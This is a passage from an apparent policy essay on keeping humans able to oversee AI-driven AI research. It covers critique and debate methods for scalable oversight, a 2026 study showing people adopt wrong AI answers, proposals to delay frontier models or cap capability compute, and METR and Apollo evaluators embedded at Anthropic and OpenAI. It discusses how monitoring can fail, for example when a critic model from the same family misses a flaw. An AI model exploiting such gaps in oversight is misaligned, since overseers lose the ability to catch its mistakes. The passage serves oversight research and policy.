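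It would be difficult to copy the licences themselves, which, as Bodkin and colleagues note, certify knowledge of engineered systems whose principles people understand well. A syllabus for a reactor can stay valid for years, whereas one for AI research might be out of date after two models. Examining people on their own recent work avoids that problem, because the questions change whenever the work does.

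Gaube and colleagues conclude more generally that oversight has to be somebody's assigned job, with training to match. Mitchell and colleagues would also give that job to someone who has nothing to gain from approving the output. Unlike a pilot's examiner, who doesn't benefit from a pass, an engineer who reviews her own agent's work before a deadline benefits from approving it.

### AI that helps people judge

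The rival answer is that people don't need to keep all these skills if AI can help them judge work they couldn't judge alone. One model could explain its reasoning, a second could criticise it, or two could argue opposite sides in front of a person. Researchers call this scalable oversight. It is meant to let people keep supervising models that become better than they are, which practice can't do.

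Early experiments were encouraging. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models debate questions about a story the human judges couldn't read. The judges answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate.

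However, those debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. This gave the judges some reliable evidence, which isn't always available when people choose a research direction.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which confidence was low, the cases where a person's judgement matters most. The AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. When people saw the AI's leading answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the items it had got right. On the items it had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

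Weighted by the number of items, the overall gain was about 10 points, so the help was worthwhile. But most of the gain came from people accepting correct answers. When the AI was wrong, they adopted its answer more than half the time, so this help does little for a company that wants a person to catch the AI's mistakes. With a second kind of help, based on subtasks, people scored 25 points lower than with the first on items the AI got right, which would put them below their unaided score.

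These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because showing someone an answer gives her a reason to accept it, while a criticism gives her something to check. Suppose a second model produces the criticism that the new filter removed 94 per cent of the Welsh pages, along with the command that counts them. The engineer can run the count without the expertise needed to understand the comparison method.

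She still depends on the critic to find the problem, and a critic from the same model family may share the weakness that caused it. If the critic finds nothing wrong, she has nothing to run. So someone has to examine part of the work without the critic's help, if only to learn how often the critic misses problems.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses these methods in production. They consider the methods compatible with audits, which could test whether people who rely on AI explanations end up understanding the work. That would be a fair test of the rival answer, because reviewers would use as much AI help as they liked and then answer questions without it.

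### Slowing the loop

Every remedy so far requires people to keep up with the agents. Limiting the pace of AI development would give them more time to do so. In August 2026, Eli Lifland and three colleagues set out several options in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. One would bar companies from using a model for AI R&D until nine months after it finished training.

With a new model every four months, researchers would work with agents about two generations old. They and the public would have months to discover a model's weaknesses before it helped build anything. A flaw that takes a year to find could pass to only one successor instead of three during that year.

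The delay wouldn't restore anyone's skills, since people could hand just as much work to the older model. It would also need auditors who could tell AI research from other uses of a model. Exceptions for safety research and monitoring would be sensible, but companies could abuse them. AI Futures Project spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals, calls them tentative, and hasn't evaluated this one as deeply as some of the others.

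Another option is to limit how many experiments companies can run, so that people have less to check. A rule could require a company to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Having to publish should discourage companies from disguising other research as safety work, because their competitors would benefit from the results.

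Critics of any American limit say it would let China win. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. If that estimate is right, the United States could slow down temporarily without losing its lead, but it couldn't do so indefinitely without an international agreement.

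Enforcing any of these rules would require people inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late, because problems such as the Hugging Face attack arose earlier in development. Apollo's business is testing AI models, so it would benefit from more access, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

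Anthropic has gone furthest. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR were working in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they have company laptops and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications, but it can have certain details removed, including customer data and information about how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

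The six independent researchers assessing risks at Anthropic can't read everything, and neither can the company's own reviewers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and predicts that the six will spend most of their capacity just keeping up.

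METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study, shows that outsiders can learn a lot, but Anthropic heavily redacted it, so little of what they learn may reach the public. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because of AI's own contribution.

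METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in the response published by ETV Bharat that the company would report on where it stood against that policy. The reported terms of METR's access let it disagree in public, which is useful, but they don't let it stop a training run.

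OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any one laboratory. That is reasonable, but it lets the companies set the pace until a government acts.

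By December 2026, the nine-month delay was still a proposal, and outside evaluators were working under voluntary agreements. Bodkin and colleagues found nothing in Anthropic's or OpenAI's original commitments about testing whether staff understand what they build. METR's researchers already have much of the access at Anthropic that a comprehension audit requires, so the company could try one without bringing in anyone new.
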